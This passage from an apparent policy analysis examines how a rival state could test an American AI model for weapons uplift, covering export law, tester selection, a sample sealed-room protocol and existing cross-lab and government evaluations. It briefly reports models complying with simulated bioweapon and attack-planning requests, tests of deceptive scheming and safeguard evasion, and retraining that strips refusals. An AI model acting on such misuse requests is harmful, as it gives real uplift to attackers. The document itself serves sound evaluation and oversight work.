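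The order lasted less than three weeks. Commerce withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* includes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that even a "deemed export" of the models no longer needed a licence. The law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as a deemed export, even inside the United States. On 19 November Commerce abolished the special export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced.

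In early December 2026, no export rule written specifically for AI models appears to stop a Chinese team from testing an American one, but more general rules could. The June order relied partly on a power to require licences where technology might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Weapons specialists sent by the Chinese government fit that description far better than most of Anthropic's customers did. Commerce could issue another such order at any time, so a host should get written permission that names the testers, the model and the data they may take away.

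The November rule could also affect where the test takes place. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Sending new chips to a neutral laboratory in Singapore would therefore require a licence. The rule also restricts chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A test would probably need far fewer, but a commercial data centre might already be close to the limit because of its other Chinese customers.

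Nuclear secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person works it out without seeing any government files. This "born secret" doctrine is still in force, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The doctrine's constitutionality is unsettled because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule.

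If a model produced a correct and original nuclear bomb design, it could plausibly count as secret from the moment the model wrote it, and a developer that let Chinese testers see it might be breaking the law. The two governments could leave nuclear weapons out of the test, but the no-uplift claim would then have to exclude them too. Alternatively, American officials with clearance could run the nuclear part of the test without the Chinese testers, but that would do little to persuade Beijing.

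Testers could also leak their own country's secrets through the questions they ask. If American specialists tested a Chinese model, their questions could contain nuclear secrets or military technology that US law forbids them to export. They would need clearance for what they typed as well as for what they took home, and Chinese testers would presumably need similar clearance under China's secrecy laws.

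### Who should do the testing

The rival's own staff can search most effectively for weapons uplift, because its weapons specialists can follow up an important answer within seconds. But they report to the government that would gain most from the host's secrets, and outsiders find their accusations the hardest to believe.

Letting the host approve the experts removes some of the danger. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the requesting state and the inspected state must approve the inspectors sent to sites suspected of banned AI work, and the inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. Each inspection also needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. An accused state cannot do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Article X* of a related treaty draft, on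 the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority vote. The voting rule would matter little in an invited test, because the host has already agreed.

A host with the right to approve the rival's experts may use it to exclude the most skilled ones. Suppose the rival nominates 24 people, of whom six are skilled enough to find well-hidden uplift. If the host knows who those six are and can reject six nominees, it can exclude them all. If it can reject only three, at least three of the six remain. Approval also lets the host keep out known intelligence officers and people from active weapons laboratories, but it doesn't stop the approved experts from talking once they are home.

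A neutral body could instead run questions that the rival supplies. Both drafts take a similar approach to testing models, though they aim to stop the development of superintelligence rather than settle claims about weapons. Under *Article XIII* of the related draft, officials of an international agency run the evaluations, and the parties may get a summary of the results. No party gains access to a model it did not train without the owner's permission. The MIRI draft has nearly the same clause. Neither draft would forbid a test by a rival, since the host would be giving the rival permission to access its model.

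The MIRI draft leaves some doubt about how well a neutral body would keep the host's secrets. Under its article on evaluations, the parties receive only a summary. Another article requires the same technical body to give the United States and China, unfiltered, everything it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance. A Chinese official could reasonably request the transcripts of an American model's evaluation under the second article, and an American official could refuse under the first. A test agreement would need to say which rule takes precedence. *Article X* of the related draft contains no such sharing clause.

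The neutral body's search would also be slower. If it returned results to the rival once a week, an eight-week test would allow only seven rounds of follow-up questions, a number that specialists in the room could manage in an hour.

The most cautious choice is to let the rival only observe while others run the tests, as the accusing state does in a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An observer could check that the testers were trying hard but couldn't redirect them, so the quality of the search would depend on the testers. The rival would have little evidence to distort, though it could still complain that the host had kept its observer away from something important.

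| Arrangement | Search strength | Leakage | Protection against false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's own staff | High | High, since they see the answers and report home | Low, unless others can repeat the finding |
| Experts the rival nominates and the host approves | Medium to high, depending on how many names the host can reject | Medium, since they can still talk at home | Medium |
| Neutral body running the rival's questions | Medium, with slow follow-up | Low to the rival, but the body holds both sides' secrets | High |
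| Rival as observer only | Low to medium, depending on who runs the test | Low | Medium |

These ratings are rough judgements, and the best choice depends on the claim. A neutral body can run a trial with novices without needing anyone's weapons secrets. Testing whether the model would help a state's weapons programme requires weapons specialists, who nearly all work for governments. For a claim that covers both novices and state programmes, approved experts seem the best compromise, provided that neutral technicians control the machines and a neutral panel checks the findings.

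### One test from invitation to deletion

Suppose an American developer claims that its closed model gives no significant biological or chemical weapons uplift to novices or trained scientists. The US government invites China to try to disprove this claim. The dates and numbers below are only one workable set.

Ninety days before the test, Washington publishes the claim, the hash of the declared model and the terms of access. The claim excludes nuclear weapons and any training on secret documents. The Commerce Department gives written permission for the test, and the government agrees to compensate the developer if its secrets leak. That promise might avoid resistance like Pfizer's in the 1990s. Both sides choose two uncommitted countries to supply technicians and a panel of weapons specialists.

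Sixty days before the test, China nominates 24 experts. The United States rejects three without giving reasons, and China picks ten of the other 21. The testers' written instructions go to the panel.

Thirty days before the test, the developer delivers six identical servers to a building in the United States. The Chinese team picks two at random for the test and takes two others apart. If the host has tampered with only one server, that server has a one-in-three chance of being used in the test and the same chance of being taken apart. If the host has tampered with all six, the team will find the changes unless they are too subtle to detect. Technicians then seal the room so that neither side can enter alone.

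Ten days before the test, the developer loads the declared model, with and without its safeguards, and the technicians check the hash. The testers deposit a hash of their main question list. They also practise on an older model in which the panel has hidden a harmless ability.

From day 1 to day 60, the testers question and retrain the model inside the sealed room. They leave phones and notes behind when they go out. The host sees how much computing they use but not what they type. Every evening the technicians release a fixed form that lists the number of attempts by each method and any access requests the host refused. An encrypted record of every session stays in the building, and the key is split between the two uncommitted countries.

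The most important rule limits what testers can ask after the model gives a potentially dangerous answer. Suppose the model proposes a convincing solution to a production problem that had delayed a real weapons programme. The tester marks the answer and stops. Two members of the panel read it in the room and decide whether it meets the threshold that both governments set in advance. If it does, the testers move to another subject without asking for the remaining steps. China then has its positive finding but not a complete recipe. The host may reply that the model would have failed at a later step, so the panel also tests the model on a harmless task of similar length and difficulty.

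If the testers find a way past the safeguards, the panel tells the developer the same day. The developer can then repair its public service, but it must leave the test copy unchanged until the test ends.

From day 61 to day 90, the testers write their report in the room. The host may ask the panel to remove commercial secrets or dangerous details, but not the verdict or the record of refused access. China has until day 90 to file a positive finding, and the panel reruns any disputed session. Both governments receive the report at the same time, and the panel publishes a version without the hazardous parts.

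The finding expires on day 240, six months after the test. If no dispute is open, the two countries destroy their parts of the key to the session record, and technicians shred the servers' drives while both sides watch. Shredding the drives also destroys the versions of the model that the testers retrained for weapons work, which may be more dangerous than the original. The panel keeps one encrypted copy of the declared model, under a separate key, in case a later team wants to try new methods. None of these steps can erase what the ten experts, who went home months earlier, remember from the test.

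## How far rivals already test each other's AI models

Competing companies have tested each other's models by agreement, and the US government has tested Chinese models that it could download without asking. No known test has combined a rival state, an invitation and a search for weapons uplift, but each existing practice has some parts of the device:

| Practice | Would the tester gain by finding uplift? | Has the host agreed? | Deepest access | Published test of weapons uplift |
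|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other in 2025 | A little, as a commercial competitor | Yes | Public service with some filters relaxed | No |
| Their planned successor in 2026 | A little | Nearly | Public service only | No, since the deal fell through |
| US tests of Chinese open-weight models | Partly | Nobody had to ask | The full weights | No |
| Independent evaluators inside American labs | No | Yes | Like an employee's, for one team at Anthropic | None known |
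| The US-China dialogue | Yes | No test agreed | None | No |

### Two competitors swap tests

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and in August they published their results simultaneously. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public programming interface (API), which is black-box access. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that these wouldn't interrupt the tests. OpenAI wanted to learn what the models were inclined to do, and did not try to estimate how likely they were to cause real harm. It tested four things:

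| Subject | What OpenAI found about Claude |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user contradicts them | Slightly better than OpenAI's o3 and well ahead of its other models |
| Resisting prompts meant to get round safeguards | Less good than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without inventing things | Refused up to 70% of questions, and accuracy was low on the rest |
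| Avoiding deceptive scheming | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall |

None of this bears directly on weapons, though Anthropic's half of the exercise came closer. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks, design biological weapons and make drugs. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds o4-mini to the models that were more willing to help with misuse. But these tests measured willingness, and a model that agrees to plan a weapon gives no uplift if the plan is useless.

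OpenAI found that Claude handled conflicting instructions better than o3, and Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models. By Calvert's reasoning, these are the most believable results of the exercise, because they went against the testers' interests. OpenAI also noticed that its automatic grader had made mistakes in one scenario, and reported that Claude did about as well as o3 after accounting for them. Still, each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave it a reason to be fair but also to be gentle.

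OpenAI also didn't search very hard for Claude's weaknesses. For the test of conflicting instructions, its red-teamers had found prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on other models, including Claude. It therefore wasn't surprised that Claude did well. A hostile tester would have spent its time finding prompts that worked on Claude. OpenAI says it used its internal tests with minimal adjustments, and it warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results.

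Some findings were already out of date when they appeared. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August and said it resisted misuse much better, so Anthropic's most alarming results described models that OpenAI was replacing.

The exercise resembled testing by a rival state in that the companies consented, a competitor did the testing and each side published a report. It lacked weapons specialists, further training of the models, an agreed threshold for uplift and a third party to settle disputes. The companies also described it as a collaboration, and neither was trying to prove that the other had lied.

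### The binding deal that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic later tried to agree on something more formal. The Information first reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, and the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised to keep none of the other's data.

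OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's AI reached the contract stage, but the companies then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a summary quoted by Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan guesses at three reasons: a tester would learn where the model breaks, it could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy, and its warnings would create a written record that might be used in court.

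The worry about copying seems unlikely to be the main reason, because both models were already on sale and a company willing to cheat could have collected answers as an ordinary customer. The worry would make more sense if the deal had lifted usage limits or filters, but that isn't among the reported terms.

Legal liability is a better candidate. Elon Musk, who has suggested a similar scheme, said that liability "would be enormous" if a lab released a model after a rival had warned about it. Under the earlier model of acceptance, this could deter even a company whose AI is safe. Suppose a clean report is worth only 2, because few customers choose a model for it, and a false accusation is 5% likely. If an accusation does 20 in harm, the company gains 0.9 on average from the test, before counting any secrets it loses. If lawsuits raise the harm to 60, the company loses 1.1 on average and refuses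 the test. A government would face less risk of being sued, but its developer would still face that risk in full, which is another reason for the host state to promise compensation.

Even if both companies had signed, their agreement would have been a fairly weak signal that their models were safe, because a company with a dangerous model could also have accepted a test limited to its public service. The promise to keep no data could have left a third party without the transcripts needed to check an accusation.

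### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has gone much further in testing Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. In 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. It also warned that their security flaws and censorship might be a risk to American users and national security. That November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

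CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine sets of problems in hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on rented servers with the developer's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that it had set the model up properly. The results depended heavily on the choice of problems:

| Problem set | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
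|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared to trail American models by about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose, and by about eight months on CAISI's. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests to make the model look bad. But DeepSeek can't rerun the problems that CAISI keeps secret, and a developer that could see them might train on them.

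None of the nine sets measured weapons uplift, although some of the science questions covered biology and chemistry.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is closer to the subject. It covers a Beijing company's model, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, never using Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not read the test questions. Testers of a closed model would have to negotiate for that privacy.

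CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private list of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. Publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right. It also left the model's refusal training in place. CAISI acknowledges that anyone can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse this one.

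The US government had the full weights, no time limit and no host to object, but the test it published measured the model's willingness to help. It did not describe training the model further on biology or running a trial with volunteers. American weapons laboratories may have done more in secret, which could settle the question for Washington but couldn't reassure anyone else unless the findings were published.

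CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Kimi K3, the Chinese model that half of Reflection's volunteers had used. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, the institutes had about a 35% chance of seeing no complete attack in ten attempts.

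Small differences in method matter too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a public test of writing attack code in the July assessment, with an error of about one point, and 24% on the same test in the joint assessment. The gap matters little in a general comparison, but it could decide a dispute between two governments that had agreed on a threshold of 22%.

Japan, an American ally, also tests Chinese models. In October 2026 its AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

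### Which way the testers lean

The US government only partly fits the role of a tester that would gain from finding uplift. It would like to show that Chinese models have weak safeguards, and it has security reasons to look for dangerous abilities. But it also wants American AI to outsell Chinese AI, which gives it a motive to report that Chinese models aren't very capable. It could use a finding of no weapons uplift to argue that American models are superior, so outsiders should give such a finding less credit than Calvert's argument would suggest. CAISI's results deserve more weight when they favor Chinese models. For example, it found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

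China appears not to have officially answered these evaluations point by point. Dong complains that Beijing sees tests built around closed American models as serving the companies that make them, which is probably a fair guide to how these evaluations look from China. CAISI's comparison of Chinese models with American ones isn't quite even. Its capability tests used American models with their outer safeguards disabled, and the Chinese developers played no part.

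Chinese researchers test American models too. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which compared models from both countries on risks that included biological and chemical ones. The results were inconclusive. The laboratory said it could not rule out a moderate level of concern for most of the models, and stronger claims would need more detailed work.

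Chinese testers have usually had less access, because the strongest American models are closed. Reflection's Beam is an exception. If Chinese weapons specialists questioned a copy that didn't refuse, published their methods and reported no significant uplift, that would be stronger evidence than anything in Reflection's own report. No such test is known.

### Why open weights leave nothing to accept

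A rival can test a downloadable model without an invitation, and with the access that the host of a closed model would be most reluctant to grant. But this removes one of the device's four parts, because outsiders can't learn anything from the host's willingness to be tested if the host can't refuse.

Releasing a model's weights is some evidence that the developer doesn't believe the model could help with weapons. Release arguably amounts to accepting every possible test, and a developer that knew its model could help with weapons would be taking a big risk by handing it to hostile specialists. But developers also release models for other reasons, such as winning users and prestige, and they may care little about an accusation that arrives after the model has spread.

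CAISI's tests of downloaded weights also come too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading, because anyone else could already have downloaded it. An invited test can take place before release, when a finding of weapons uplift can still keep the model off the internet.

In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such warnings can also serve as advertising, but Z.ai did delay the release. That left some time in which a test before release might have fitted, though two weeks is only half of the European code's 20 business days and far less than a rival state's test for weapons uplift would need. A developer that wanted a rival's verdict before release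 would have to wait for months while its competitors released their own models.

### Evaluators with no side

American developers have given their deepest outside access to evaluators who aren't rivals. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

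The comparison with bank examiners overstates how independent AI evaluators are. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) consider a threat to independence.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But Reuters reports that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies reportedly feared that evaluators working inside one company would carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having employees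 watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR later appeared in both companies' announcements, so any such bar evidently did not apply to whole organisations, although it may still apply to individual staff.

The hardest disputes are over information that is both a trade secret and evidence of a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what evaluators need to judge that risk can overlap with what labs regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. Those arguments were between American companies and evaluators the companies had chosen. A Chinese team's report on an American model would raise the same arguments, plus new ones about national security.

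Outsiders can see that a report has been redacted and ask what was removed, but they may not be able to tell that it was delayed, particularly if the evaluator doesn't announce when it finished. A host that can delay publication has a reason to delay only bad results, so its record will look better at any given time than it is. In a test between states, delivering the report to both governments at the same time, on a date fixed beforehand, would prevent this.

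Embedded evaluators therefore have strong access and little motive to invent findings. They can also see a company's unreleased work, which a test of one declared model would miss. But they lack an adversary's motive and, usually, a state's secret knowledge of weapons. They may also hesitate to offend the company that controls their future access. A suspicious government in Beijing would have little reason to treat an American nonprofit's clean report as independent of the United States.

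### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. At the leaders' summit a few days later, besides the incident channel that Wu reported, the two countries agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The White House said the next high-level exchange on AI's risks and benefits would take place by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

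Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the incident channel to let either side quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Unlike in a hostile test, each government would report on itself, and the other would have to take its word. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

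The two sides may also disagree about who decides when an incident is serious enough to report. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, says that China insists on reciprocity and doesn't want one side to set the threshold alone. The commentary isn't an official source, but the two sides could dispute what "serious" means in an incident report, just as they could dispute what "significant" means in a no-uplift claim.

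The next round of talks was still pending on 17 November, and neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had taken place. It may have been postponed, or the two sides may have met without publicising it. There is no public sign that they discussed letting one country's experts test the other's models.

### From joint red-teaming to shared methods

The idea of joint testing predates this diplomacy. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, which are modest steps, such as hotlines between capitals, that reduce the risk of states misreading each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the workshop's proceedings, lists six such measures, including collaborative red-teaming and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. In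 2025 Castro made a similar proposal for joint exercises between American and Chinese researchers.

Joint red-teaming has the host's consent and could bring in weapons specialists from both countries. But the team has to agree on what to try and what to report, so its American and Chinese members could each steer it away from the weak points of their own country's models. Both governments would find the report easier to accept, but it would be less convincing to third countries that suspect them of going easy on each other. Allied governments already test models jointly. American and British institutes tested one together before its release in 2024, but neither government had much to gain from embarrassing the other.

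Sheehan asks for less than a joint team. He wants the two countries to share testing approaches while each tests its own models, because he doubts that binding agreements with strong enforcement are achievable for now. Such an exchange needs little trust. If the Chinese side shares a method for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons, American testers can try it on their own models and see whether it works. Neither side has to let a foreign team see a developer's model or a weapons laboratory's files.

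Exchanging methods proves nothing about any particular model. Neither country has agreed to be tested, so outsiders have no signal, and neither has searched the other's model for uplift. A shared method may also help a dishonest host prepare for the questions it will face later. Sheehan's approach is better seen as a way to settle what the two countries would measure if they ever agreed to test each other.

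American and Chinese specialists could discuss *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), a draft NIST guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. NIST is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027. The specialists could also try the same procedure on an old open-weight model, using a harmless laboratory task, and compare results. If they couldn't agree on how much that model helped, they would have little chance of agreeing about a new one with a weapons accusation at stake.
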